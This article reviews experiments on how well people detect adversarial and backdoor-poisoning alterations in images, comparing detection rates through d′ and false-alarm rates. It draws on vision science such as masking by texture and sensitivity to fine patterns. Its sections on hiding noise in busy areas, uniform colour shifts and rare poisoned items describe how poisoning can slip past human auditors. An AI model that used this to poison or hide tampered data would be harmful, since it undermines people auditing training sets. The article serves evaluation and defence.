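| Altered pictures flagged, out of 100 | 76 | 62 | 68 |
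| Untouched pictures flagged, out of 9,900 | 518 | 1,234 | 2,346 |
| Share of flagged pictures that are altered | 13% | 5% | 3% |

With no originals to compare against, the auditor ends up with about 2,400 flagged pictures, some 97 per cent of them unaltered. That is still better than choosing at random, since nearly 3 per cent of the flagged pictures are altered, compared with 1 per cent of all the pictures. But the auditor would need another way to check the flagged pictures, and 32 altered ones would go unflagged. The result is much worse when alterations are rarer. If 0.05 per cent of the pictures were altered, as in one of the training sets that Li and colleagues poisoned, only about one flagged picture in 700 would be altered.

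The share of flagged pictures that are actually altered also depends heavily on the collection. With MNIST-M's false-alarm rate of 48.8 per cent, that share would be no more than 2 per cent, even if the auditor caught all 100 altered pictures. With a rate of 5.5 per cent, the upper limit for ImageNet, the maximum share would be about 16 per cent.

All this assumes that the students' rates would carry over to an audit, which is doubtful. Liu and colleagues give the share of untouched pictures only for the side-by-side test, where it was 10 per cent. If the share was similar in the other two tests, most of the pictures the students saw were altered. An auditor who expected far fewer alterations might flag only 1 per cent of untouched pictures. With the referenceless d′ of 1.18, this auditor would flag about 112 pictures in total, of which 11 per cent would be altered, but would catch only 13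 of the 100 altered pictures.

### Other comparisons with and without a reference

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with a new set of attacks. But researchers in computer graphics and face recognition have run both conditions with other kinds of alteration, and most of their results point in the same direction.

In *New Measurements Reveal Weaknesses of Image Quality Metrics in Evaluating Graphics Artifacts* (2012), Čadík, Herzog and colleagues studied pictures that a computer calculates from a three-dimensional model of a scene. Shortcuts in the calculation leave flaws such as noise, jagged edges and wrong brightness. Thirty-five observers used a digital paintbrush to mark the flaws while seeing only the flawed picture. The 21 who completed both sessions then marked the flaws with a high-quality version shown beside it.

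People marked similar areas with and without the reference. The rank correlation (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation) was 0.88 for an older set of 10 images and 0.85 for 27 new ones, though Čadík and colleagues warn that the large areas nobody marked may inflate these figures. Fewer people marked any given flaw when they had no reference, and the flaws they missed were often smooth. In a picture of a Buddha statue, for example, processing had changed the brightness of the background, which people marked when they could see the reference but seldom without it. People without the reference also marked jagged edges on the statue's pedestal that were present in the reference too.

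These results resemble Liu and colleagues' contrast between patches and colour filters. Observers can see a local flaw against its surroundings, but a gradual change in brightness could equally be due to the lighting. The comparison has a similar weakness, because observers without the reference had to mark "objectionable" distortions, while those with it had to mark any difference they noticed.

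Observers agreed with each other no less when the reference was missing. In regions that at least 5 per cent of people had marked, the coefficient of agreement was 0.49 without the reference and 0.41 with it, where 1 means everyone responded identically. Perhaps people without the reference marked mainly the obvious flaws, which are easier to agree on. Graphics specialists spotted more than other observers in only a few cases.

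Professionals who check identity documents also do worse with a single image. A face morph blends photographs of two people into one portrait that both may be able to use as a passport photograph. In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) asked border guards, passport officers, forensic examiners and other specialists to identify morphs. When they could compare the portrait with a trusted photograph from an airport-style border gate, 469 participants averaged 64.1 per cent accuracy. When they saw only the portrait, 410 averaged 59.0 per cent. These figures are the mean of the accuracy on morphs and on genuine portraits, so always answering "morph" would score 50 per cent.

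Scores declined in every occupational group. Those of face comparison specialists fell from 72.6 to 64.6 per cent, and those of border guards from 64.7 to 55.2. But Godage and colleagues used different sets of portraits in the two tests, and suggest that lower image quality may have contributed to the decline. Their trusted photograph was also a separate picture of the person, taken on another day, rather than the original used to make the morph. Observers therefore had to allow for changes in lighting and expression, which may be why the reference helped so little.

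Earlier studies summarised by Godage and colleagues disagree about whether a reference helps people detect morphs. Makrushin and colleagues found that people detected about 65 per cent of morphs in single images and about 94 per cent when they could compare the portrait with a video of the traveller. Zhang and colleagues found that experienced observers scored 97 per cent on single images but 86 per cent with a reference. The Zhang result is weak evidence that a reference can make detection worse, because it comes from 14 people in one condition and five in the other.

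A missing original can also change which picture people prefer. *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020) concerns programs that generate the frame between two others in a video. In one study, people chose the better of two generated frames without seeing the true one. In a later study, people saw the true frame and chose the version more faithful to it. The two studies' scores for the same frames had a rank correlation of only 0.54. Blur sometimes made a frame look better when the true frame was not shown, which reversed the order of the programs. The later study also exaggerated the flaws to make them easier to see, so the missing original accounts for only part of the disagreement.

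## Which changes does the eye notice, and in which pictures?

Vision scientists call the smallest change that an observer reliably notices the just noticeable difference. The cutoff for "reliably" is a convention. *A psychophysical performance-based approach to the quality assessment of image processing algorithms* (Baker, Summers and colleagues, 2022) uses a common one, in which the observer sees two pictures and must pick the altered one 75 per cent of the time.

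That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. People can therefore still detect a change slightly below the just noticeable difference, but less often.

The just noticeable difference also varies with the starting conditions. The Visual Image Processing Laboratory measured it for noise in artificial colour patches at four brightness levels and four levels of existing noise, collecting more than 10,000 judgements. Brightness matters because of Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable increase in light is roughly a fixed proportion of the light already there. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) includes this law among the basic facts that a model of human vision should reproduce.

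The same change in pixel value alters the amount of light by a larger proportion in dark areas than in bright ones. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023), in *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, assume a screen whose light output grows with the square of the pixel value. On that screen, raising a dark grey from 40 to 48 increases the light by 44 per cent, while raising a pale grey from 200 to 208 increases it by 8 per cent. The usual limit of 8/255 therefore allows more conspicuous changes in dark areas, although reflections from a well-lit room can hide differences in the darkest parts of a screen.

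### Fine patterns and the size of the display

The eye is also more sensitive to some patterns than to others. Vision scientists test this with stripes. They measure the fineness of the stripes in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. The contrast of the stripes is the difference in luminance between the light and dark parts, divided by the sum of the two luminances. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which the observer can detect the stripes. According to *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*, a plot of contrast sensitivity against cycles per degree is shaped roughly like an upside-down U, so sensitivity is highest for stripes of intermediate fineness.

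Where the peak falls depends on the test. The reference curve that Hepburn and colleagues use peaks at about 3 cycles per degree. The measurements in *Biometry and visual function of a healthy cohort in Leipzig, Germany* peak at 6 and are lowest at 18, the finest pattern tested. These measurements also decline with age at every frequency among people aged 20 to 69, so a study of students may overstate what older inspectors would see.

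The number of cycles per degree that reaches the eye depends on the display as well as the image file. Suppose a screen has 40 pixels per degree, and an alteration makes columns of pixels alternately lighter and darker. Each cycle is two columns wide, so when each image pixel fills one screen pixel, the pattern has 20 cycles per degree. If the viewer enlarges the picture fourfold, each cycle covers eight screen pixels and the pattern has 5 cycles per degree, which is close to the peak of the contrast sensitivity curve.

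We can roughly estimate how much difference this makes. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a screen towards and away from 18 people to find the finest patterns they could see. The average limit for black-and-white patterns was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree. In their model, the logarithm of sensitivity falls in a straight line as the pattern gets finer. If a viewer needs a contrast of 0.5 per cent at 5 cycles per degree and 100 per cent at 47, the straight line puts the threshold at 20 cycles per degree at about 3.3 per cent, between six and seven times the threshold at 5.

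| | Native size | Enlarged fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Screen pixels in one cycle | 2 | 8 |
| Cycles per degree | 20 | 5 |
| Contrast needed on plain grey | About 3.3% | About 0.5% |
| Columns 8 steps above and below mid-grey (12% contrast) | Above threshold | Above threshold |
| Columns 1 step above and below mid-grey (1.6% contrast) | Below threshold | Above threshold |

The contrasts in the last two rows again assume that light grows with the square of the pixel value. On a plain background, a pattern that uses the full budget of 8/255 should be visible at either size. The one-step pattern should be visible only when enlarged, and even then the detail in a real photograph would often hide it. Random noise contains coarse patterns as well as fine ones, so people can see some of it at native size. Enlarging the picture fourfold lowers all of the noise's spatial frequencies to about 5 cycles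 per degree or less.

Liu and colleagues enlarged only the small pictures fourfold. If they shrank the ImageNet pictures from the usual 224 pixels to 200, the finest pattern in those pictures would have needed 22.4 cycles per degree on the assumed screen, which can show no more than 20. The resizing would have blurred that pattern away or turned it into a coarser one. The display therefore probably made noise easier to see in the small pictures and weakened it in the ImageNet ones.

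### Fine colour detail

Image formats such as JPEG usually store colour at half the resolution of brightness, on the assumption that people see less fine detail in colour. Ashraf and colleagues found this to be only partly true. People could see detail up to 53 pixels per degree in yellow-violet patterns, but up to 89 in red-green ones, almost as high as in black-and-white ones. The researchers didn't adjust the colours to each person's eyes, so small brightness differences may have helped some people see the red-green patterns.

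The disadvantage of colour grows away from the centre of gaze. Ten degrees to the side, the black-and-white limit fell by a factor of 2.3, to about 41 pixels per degree. The red-green limit fell by a factor of 4.9, to about 18, and the yellow-violet limit by a factor of 4.8, to about 11. On the 40-pixel screen, someone looking straight at a strong alternating pattern could therefore see it in any of these colours. If the pattern were ten degrees to the side of their gaze, they could barely make it out in black and white and would miss it in red-green or yellow-violet.

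These limits apply to strong patterns, and adversarial noise is usually weak. It also rarely changes colour alone. Raising a pixel's red, green and blue values together makes it brighter, while raising one and lowering another mainly changes its colour. Noise that changes the three values independently does some of both, so its brightness changes can be visible even when its colour changes are too fine to see.

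### How texture hides noise

Noise is harder to see on a busy background than on a plain one, an effect known as masking. A common explanation is that nerve cells responding to a pattern dampen one another, so a small addition makes less difference where there is already a lot of activity. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a pattern when the background pattern's contrast was 40 per cent than when it was 15 per cent. Vila-Tomás and colleagues add that masking is stronger when the background resembles the pattern it hides, so faint vertical stripes should be harder to spot on a fence of upright slats than on horizontal floorboards.

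In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk measured how well photographs mask noise. They added noise to the middle of greyscale pictures of textures, outlines, faces and other subjects, and asked 13 observers which of two versions contained it. The original stayed on the screen throughout. An automatic procedure raised or lowered the noise after each answer until it found the observer's threshold.

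People could detect fainter noise on a uniform grey picture than on any photograph. They also detected noise of 5 to 10 cycles per degree more easily than noise of 10 to 20, as the contrast sensitivity curve predicts.

The observers said they looked for where the noise was easiest to see. Winkler and Süsstrunk therefore moved a 9-pixel-wide square over the noisy area and measured how much the brightness of the original picture varied inside it. The variation in the smoothest square predicted the noise threshold with a correlation of 0.95, whereas measures of the whole picture, such as its overall energy, were not useful. Doubling the variation in the smoothest square raised the threshold by about two-thirds. A busy street scene with one clear patch of sky may therefore hide noise poorly if the noise covers the whole picture.

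People largely agree on which pictures hide noise. Hepburn and colleagues added equally strong noise to different pictures, with a typical change of between 4 and 5 steps out of 255. They showed people two pairs at a time, each an original and its noisy version, and asked which pair looked more alike. One observer's scores for the 30 pairs correlated at about 0.92 with the combined scores of five others. These observers could see the originals, though, so they did not have to decide whether the grain belonged in the picture.

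### An attack confined to busy areas

If texture hides noise, an alteration confined to textured areas should be harder to notice. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2020) with 35 people and 80 ImageNet photographs. They made two adversarial examples from each photograph, one with changes spread over the whole picture and one with changes only in visually complex areas.

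Participants saw the original next to itself or one of the altered versions for 5 seconds and answered "identical" or "different". Each person judged all 240 pairs. On average, they answered "identical" for fewer than half of the pairs with the ordinary attack and more than half of those with the confined one, a very large difference of 2.29 standard deviations. They almost always recognised identical pairs.

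Participants in Göpfert and colleagues' test noticed some of the confined changes. They answered "identical" significantly less often for those pairs than for truly identical ones, so the paper's conclusion that people did not perceive the changes as different from the originals goes too far. In the appendix, the researchers also mention faint flaws around strong edges. Because the observers had the original, the experiment tested invisibility, not visual benignness. Without the original, the confined changes would probably be even harder to notice, since a viewer can't easily tell whether a little extra roughness in foliage or gravel was there from the start.

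### Edges and recognisable objects

*The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff* reports that other distortions are also harder to detect in textures than in scenes. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* found that people were more sensitive to texture-like distortions in scene-like pictures than in texture-like ones. Rearranging the blades in a patch of grass barely changes how it looks, but a similar rearrangement can break the outline of a window.

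A complicated picture therefore hides some alterations better than others. In a picture of a building with many windows, viewers may miss grain added to the brickwork but still notice a warp, because they expect the window frames to be straight.

But people are also surprisingly tolerant of warps. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* mentions that people with metamorphopsia, an eye condition that distorts shapes, often don't notice the distortion in everyday life. One reason may be that real scenes contain many overlapping objects, which can obscure distortions. This may also help explain why people found the slight warp in WaNet so hard to notice.

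### Size and content in the attack experiment

Liu and colleagues found the same effect of content in their test with three clean samples. Noise was harder to notice in complex ImageNet photographs than in smaller, simpler pictures. Detection rates were high for most attacks on SYNDIGIT pictures, which show a simple digit on a clean background. They also describe noise as very noticeable on a blue sky or a white wall, and consider a budget of 8/255 too large to go unnoticed in practice.

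Small patches were harder to notice in ImageNet pictures too. A 4-by-4-pixel patch covers 1/64 of a CIFAR-10 picture but only about 1/3,100 of a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture. The display increased this difference because CIFAR-10 pictures were enlarged and ImageNet pictures were shrunk. On a screen with 40 pixels per degree, the patch would be 0.4 degrees wide in the CIFAR-10 picture and about 0.09 degrees in the ImageNet one. The warp and the blended Hello Kitty image were also less noticeable in ImageNet pictures.

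The numerical scores that Liu and colleagues computed for each attack followed very similar patterns in all six collections, so they largely did not reflect the differences that people saw. This is unsurprising for a score based on the size of the pixel changes, because it is the same whether those changes fall on a white wall or on gravel.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from content, because the ImageNet pictures were also larger, sharper and displayed differently. A better comparison would use smooth and busy photographs of the same resolution, displayed at the same size.

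Because ImageNet's false-alarm rate is low, an attack can have a lower detection rate there than on other collections even though people are better at telling its ImageNet pictures from untouched ones. If people detected an attack in 40 per cent of ImageNet pictures, with at most 5.5 per cent false alarms, their d′ would be at least 1.35. A detection rate of 50 per cent with the average false-alarm rate for all the collections would give a d′ of only 1.15.

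### Faces, eyes and the direction of gaze

People tend to look at faces early, and at the eyes in particular, so an alteration there is more likely to fall at the centre of gaze, where the eye resolves the finest detail. Familiarity should also help viewers notice it, since most know that an iris is round and that a person's eyes usually match. Because of masking, however, grain should show up more on a smooth cheek than in hair or a beard, even if the viewer looks at both.

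Where a viewer looks matters less when the picture is small. On the assumed screen, a picture 200 pixels wide covers 5 degrees of visual angle, so when a viewer looks at its middle, every part is within about 3.5 degrees of the centre of gaze. A portrait that fills a monitor extends much further, and viewers may miss an alteration in a corner because they never look there.

### What a viewer can still notice without the original

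Noise remains fairly easy to detect without the original. Baker and colleagues showed three observers two different greyscale photographs in succession, each for a tenth of a second, and asked which contained added noise. In a pilot test, one observer also did the task with the same photograph shown twice, once with noise and once without. The thresholds were only about a fifth lower than with different photographs. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person and even the main task included a clean photograph. But it agrees with the finding that people noticed noise from backdoor attacks about equally often with and without the original.

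Viewers can spot grain in part of a clear sky without seeing the original because they can compare it with the smooth sky around it. A repeated pattern also stands out if it continues across unrelated surfaces, such as a face and the wall behind it. Viewers can recognize a bent door frame because they know door frames are straight, but a bent branch is harder to detect because branches come in many shapes.

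A colour can be implausible in the same way. Most people would question green skin or a purple lawn, but few would question a blue car that was red in the original. A change of hue is therefore easier to hide in some objects than in others, even if the pixel values change by the same amount.

Such comparisons work best when the inconsistency is obvious. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* describes an experiment by Farid and Bravo with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Observers recognised the tampering almost every time when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two lights at different positions on the same side of the room.

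A uniform shift in brightness or hue leaves little to compare within the picture because every part changes together. The result can look like the same scene with a different exposure, camera setting or light. Viewers seem to rely on the ratios between the light from different surfaces, which stay almost constant when the lighting changes. The observers in *Misidentifying illuminant changes in natural scenes* saw either real changes of lighting or versions corrected to keep those ratios constant, and often mistook the corrected versions for the real changes. But they watched a scene change rather than judging a single picture. The experiment suggests why a viewer might accept a colour filter as ordinary lighting, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

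Even a uniform shift leaves cues if it is large enough. Raising every pixel value by 65 turns every value above 190 into 255, so clouds and white shirts lose detail. It also turns black into dark grey, which can make the picture look hazy.

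## How often are published attacks noticed when people see one image at a time?

Liu and colleagues collected tens of thousands of judgements on 20 attacks, but most other evidence about single images comes from small tests in papers that introduce a new attack. Researchers usually mix altered and untouched images, show them one by one and ask which are altered. The published detection rates run from 3 to 99 per cent. Some of that range comes from differences between the attacks, and the rest comes from what the researchers told people to look for, how many of the images they had altered, and how readily people flagged images as altered.

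The chance level for a detection rate is the false-alarm rate. Some of these papers don't report a false-alarm rate, and others compare the detection rate with 50 per cent instead.

### People who did not expect an attack

In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, Flanery and Chamon, 2024), people had no particular reason to suspect tampering. The attack exploits the way image models shrink every picture to a fixed size before processing it. The attacker hides one picture inside a larger one. For example, a photograph of a dog turns into a cat when the software shrinks it, but at full size it still looks like a dog with small dots scattered over it.

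Of the 129 people who answered the survey, 78 met its requirements. Most were students, with an average of 3.3 years' experience in computer science and less than five months in industry. They read that a colleague's model was doing badly at telling cats from dogs, looked at its design and some of its training pictures, and ranked four possible explanations: the pictures, the training settings, the choice of model, or no problem. Kelly and colleagues had altered every picture and made the dots more conspicuous than usual.

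On average, people ranked the pictures as the most likely cause. But when they explained their choice, only 2 of the 78 wrote that someone had tampered with the pictures, and 5 more mentioned noise. Others thought the dogs looked too much like cats, or that the sample was biased.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that 3 per cent of people discovered the attack. More may have seen the dots but taken them for poor image quality, since the question was about a failing model, not about anything odd in the pictures. When the researchers later revealed the attack, 49 per cent said they had considered one. That figure is probably too high, because people answered after learning of the attack. This part of the survey also included no unaltered pictures, so we can't tell from it how many people would blame tampering whenever a model performs badly.

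In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced AdvCam, an attack that makes large changes but disguises them as something ordinary, such as stains or snow on a road sign. They showed single pictures to 130 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether each was "natural and realistic", without mentioning tampering in the question. The 1,953 answers covered three attacks.

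- People rejected 81.0 per cent of pictures altered by AdvPatch, which puts a garish round patch on the object.
- They rejected 22.7 per cent of pictures altered by PGD, a standard noise attack, with a budget of 16/255.
- They rejected 19.3 per cent of AdvCam's pictures.

Unlike the workers in Liu and colleagues' trial on the same website, the workers in Duan and colleagues' study evidently did not guess, because they rejected the three kinds of image at different rates. The difference between AdvCam and PGD is 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD.

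The AdvCam paper doesn't mention any untouched photographs in its test, so we can't tell how stealthy a 19.3 per cent rejection rate is. If the workers would have rejected 19.3 per cent of ordinary photographs too, they couldn't tell AdvCam's pictures from real ones at all. If they would have rejected 5 per cent, d′ is 0.78, and if 1 per cent, it is 1.46. AdvCam's pictures came from ImageNet, and the students in Liu and colleagues' experiment flagged fewer than 5.5 per cent of untouched ImageNet pictures. At that rate, d′ would be at least 0.73, though the students were answering a different question.

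### The same people after an explanation

Kelly and colleagues then told their 78 respondents about the attack and the dots it leaves, and quizzed them on seven new pictures, three of them altered. On average, people marked 57.3 per cent of the altered pictures and 37.1 per cent of the untouched ones. If they had chosen the same number at random, they would have marked about 46 per cent of each.

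The yes/no formula gives a d′ of 0.51, so people were poor at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones even though they had just learned what to look for. Without the false-alarm rate, a short explanation would seem to raise detection from 3 per cent to 57 per cent. Much of that increase must come from people being more willing to mark a picture, and some from the change of question, since ticking suspicious pictures is easier than thinking of tampering unprompted.

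Only 22 per cent of the respondents had heard of such attacks before. The others marked more of both the altered and the untouched pictures. We would expect this if the news of an attack had lowered their criterion for marking a picture, so it doesn't show that they saw the dots any better. The quiz had only four untouched pictures, though, so one naturally grainy photograph could have raised the false-alarm rate considerably.

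### Trained observers and warped traffic signs

Nguyen and Tran (2021) gave their observers more preparation when they tested WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture. They first taught 40 people how the attack works and what its results look like, then asked them whether each of 50 pictures was genuine. The pictures were 25 German traffic signs and an altered copy of each. They repeated the test for four older backdoor triggers, with 2,000 answers for each.

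The paper gives the percentage of wrong answers for altered and untouched pictures, from which we can calculate the rest.

| Trigger | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.91 |
| Second image blended in | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.47 |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.87 |
| Artificial reflection (ReFool) | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.12 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.23 |

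WaNet was much harder to notice than the older triggers. People misjudged 28.0 per cent of all the pictures in its test, compared with at most 7.7 per cent for any of them. Nguyen and Tran conclude that it is "stealthy and hard to detect, even with trained people". They add that people missed 38.6 per cent of the altered signs, not far from the 50 per cent expected from random answers.

Participants flagged only 17.4 per cent of the untouched signs as altered. Someone guessing at that rate would have missed 82.6 per cent of the altered signs. Participants were right 72 per cent of the time, so the warp was hard but far from impossible to detect.

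They did much better than the students in Liu and colleagues' experiment, whose d′ on the same attack was only about 0.25. This may be partly because they were trained and partly because traffic signs have familiar shapes. Of the two WaNet pictures that people caught most often, one showed a round sign that was not quite round, and the other showed a sign with a slightly curved right edge. The students also judged animals, household objects and handwritten digits, where a small distortion is less obvious.

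The design also helped the trained observers because the 50 pictures included both versions of every sign. People who remembered the undistorted version could compare the warped one with it, which an inspector who has only the warped picture couldn't do. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from training. Measuring that would require a second group who judged the same signs without training.

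### Low detection rates from observers who discriminate well

Zhao, Li and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). The attack adds noise to a picture so that a model that describes images and answers questions about them responds as if the picture showed something else. People labelled 25 altered and 25 untouched images, shown in random order, as "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of people.

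With a budget of 16/255, people flagged 42 per cent of the altered images and 2 per cent of the untouched ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that 58 per cent of the altered images passed even though people knew to look for perturbations. But the two rates give a d′ of 1.85, so these people distinguished altered from untouched images better than WaNet's observers did. Their detection rate was almost 20 points lower because they were much more reluctant to call an image altered, with a criterion of 1.13 compared with 0.32.

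M-Attack-V2 was easier to notice than WaNet, but ranking the two attacks by detection rate or accuracy would reverse that order. M-Attack-V2's observers were right 70 per cent of the time and WaNet's 72 per cent. If both groups had set a neutral criterion, they would have been right about 82 and 73 per cent of the time, respectively.

A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent makes d′ uncertain. With 25 untouched images per person, that is one false alarm for every two people, and the rate varied between groups with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the rate were 3.6 per cent, d′ would be 1.60, still above WaNet's 1.23. The order would also stay the same if the evidence for altered images were twice as spread out as the evidence for untouched ones.

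Halving the budget to 8/255 lowered the detection rate by about a third, from 42 to 27.4 per cent. False alarms rose from 2 to 6.9 per cent, so d′ fell by more than half, to 0.88. WaNet's test also produced more false alarms for the warp than for any of the triggers that were easier to spot. When people know that some images are altered but can't see how, they seem to start finding signs of alteration in ordinary images.

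### Tests that mix several attacks

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks with each other. Ten people each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told the participants that exactly half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

| Attack | Share of its images that people picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
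| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

The four percentages have to average 50, because each person had to pick half the images. People would have picked about 50 per cent of each attack's images whether all four attacks were invisible or all four were glaring. M-Attack-V2's 32 per cent therefore shows only that its images looked less altered than those of AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, and isn't a detection rate.

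The test is useful for comparing the four attacks because the budget and the observers were the same for all of them. The budget of 16/255 doesn't determine how noticeable an attack is.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) showed eight people 50 images from each of four attacks and 50 clean images, one at a time and in random order. They asked, "Is this image original or modified?" Because all the images appeared in one test, people had to judge them by the same criterion, so the false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent applies to all four attacks.

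| Attack | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 88.5% | 2.57 |
| LTA (the new attack) | 81.0% | 2.25 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 2.24 |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 1.20 |

In a design like this, the detection rates rank the attacks in the same order as d′, but they don't show on their own how close an attack comes to being undetectable. Shaar and colleagues report the share of images that people judged original, which was 57 per cent for DiffAttack's images and 91.5 per cent for clean ones. They give 50 per cent as the chance level, which makes people seem to have done no better than guessing on DiffAttack's images, but the right comparison is with the clean images. People could tell the two apart about as well as WaNet's trained observers could tell warped signs from genuine ones.

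People caught LTA's images as often as those of GI-FGSM, a noise attack, even though LTA makes smooth changes that follow the objects in the picture. Such changes might be expected to be harder to notice than the fine noise most attacks add, because a gradual change could belong to the scene. LTA also aims to keep changes within 16/255, but it penalises larger changes rather than forbidding them. Shaar and colleagues call their study small-scale and treat its results as a rough indication. Eight people are enough to distinguish 43 per cent from 81 per cent, but not 81.0 from 80.8.

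### Hidden logos, judged by people and by GPT-4o

A different kind of alteration adds an object that could plausibly have been there. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended logos into pictures used to train an image generator. The generator then learns to add the logo to its own pictures, even when users don't request it. A logo might appear on a backpack. The researchers told evaluators that an attacker might have manipulated some of the images, then showed them 25 altered and 25 original images one at a time. The evaluators decided whether to accept each image for training.

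People seldom rejected the blended logos as manipulated, but easily caught logos that the researchers had pasted at random positions. Evaluators who rejected a picture had to choose a reason, and the researchers counted a detection only when that reason was manipulation. They would therefore not count someone who noticed a misshapen logo but chose "bad quality".

The original pictures were also likely to contain odd details, because one set came from an image generator and the other consisted of tarot cards. Jang and colleagues left out pictures, such as snowfields, in which the logo had repeatedly failed to blend in, so the low detection rate may not hold for plainer pictures.

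Jang and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It rejected altered pictures slightly more often than people did, but it rejected the originals nearly as often, so it could hardly tell the two apart. Its rejection rate for altered pictures alone would have made it seem better than people at detecting them. Current models are much more capable, so the result may no longer hold for them.

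GPT-4o did better when Jang and colleagues showed it several pictures together and asked about the set. It could then pick out the recurring logo, and after finding it in one picture, it consistently found it in later ones. The human evaluators could also have noticed the repetition, since all 25 altered pictures contained the same logo, but they saw the pictures one at a time with originals in between.

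### Professional labellers

For *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 people who check training images for a living from three data-labelling companies. The researchers prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, poisoned 10 per cent of each set using a different attack for each, and gave each set to three labellers. The labellers saw each picture with its label and had to decide whether it was clean and matched the label.

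They wrongly flagged 9.13 per cent of the clean items. How many poisoned ones they caught depended on what the attacker had changed.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Detection rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 91.7% | 2.7 |
| The picture and the label | 10 | 89.2% | 2.6 |
| Only the picture | 5 | Below 14% | At most 0.25 |

The values of d′ are approximate because they were calculated using the overall false-alarm rate for all three groups, but there is little doubt about the pattern. The labellers were very good at noticing wrong labels, such as "truck" on a picture of a frog, but were close to guessing when the label was right and only the pixels had changed. Zeng and colleagues correctly compare the last result with a chance level of 90 per cent, the share of poisoned items that someone would miss by flagging 10 per cent of all items at random. The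 labellers missed more than 86 per cent.

The 89.2 per cent in the middle row is therefore weak evidence about whether people can see a trigger. That kind of attack changes the label to one that doesn't fit the image, so a labeller can flag the item without noticing the trigger. If the attacker leaves the labels alone, that obvious clue is missing, and almost nothing else revealed the attacks in this test.

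The students in Liu and colleagues' experiment caught 70 to 80 per cent of noise from backdoor attacks, with false-alarm rates similar to those of the professional labellers. A stricter criterion therefore can't explain why the labellers did so much worse. Part of the gap may be due to differences between the attacks. The task also directed the labellers' attention to whether the picture matched its label, and each labeller had 1,000 pictures to check, compared with 20 for a student. At the students' pace of about 3.3 seconds per picture, 1,000 pictures would take 55 minutes. Experience in labelling may also not help people recognise manipulation.

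Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could pick out the clean set of images that many automatic defences need. Inspection hardly helps when an attacker alters only the image: about 9.5 per cent of the items labellers accept are still poisoned, compared with 10 per cent at the start. When the attacker also changes the label, that share falls to about 1.3 per cent, which may still be too high for these defences. One method for removing backdoors left the attack working 13 per cent of the time when its set of 1,000 images was clean, and 82 per cent of the time when 8 of them were poisoned.

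### The tests on a common scale

Detection rates are easier to compare at the same false-alarm rate. The last column below shows the share of altered images each group would have detected, estimated from d′, if it had flagged 5 per cent of untouched images.

| Test | People | Share altered | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Estimated detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, after the explanation | 78 | 43% | 57% | 37% | 13% |
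| Nguyen and Tran, WaNet | 40 | 50% | 61% | 17% | 34% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 16/255 | Ten groups | 50% | 42% | 2% | 58% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8/255 | Ten groups | 50% | 27% | 7% | 22% |
| Shaar and colleagues, LTA | 8 | 80% | 81% | 9% | 73% |
| Shaar and colleagues, DiffAttack | 8 | 80% | 43% | 9% | 33% |
| Zeng and colleagues, image-only attacks | 15 | 10% | Below 14% | 9% | At most 8% |

Kelly and colleagues' respondents have the third-highest detection rate in the table but the second-lowest estimate in the last column. M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 ranks higher in the last column than it does by raw detection rate. DiffAttack and the full-budget version of M-Attack-V2 have almost the same raw detection rate, but people would catch far more of M-Attack-V2's images if false-alarm rates were equal.

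These estimates remove differences in criterion, but not the other differences between the tests. The tests used different pictures, and some observers knew exactly what kind of change to look for.

### When altered images are rare

In all these tests except the one with professional labellers, at least 43 per cent of the images were altered. Someone inspecting real training data would usually see a far smaller share of altered images, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely find.

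Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a target among other objects. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the displays did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed this to a change in criterion, because people's sensitivity stayed about the same. Several attempts to make people adopt a better criterion failed, but short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped.

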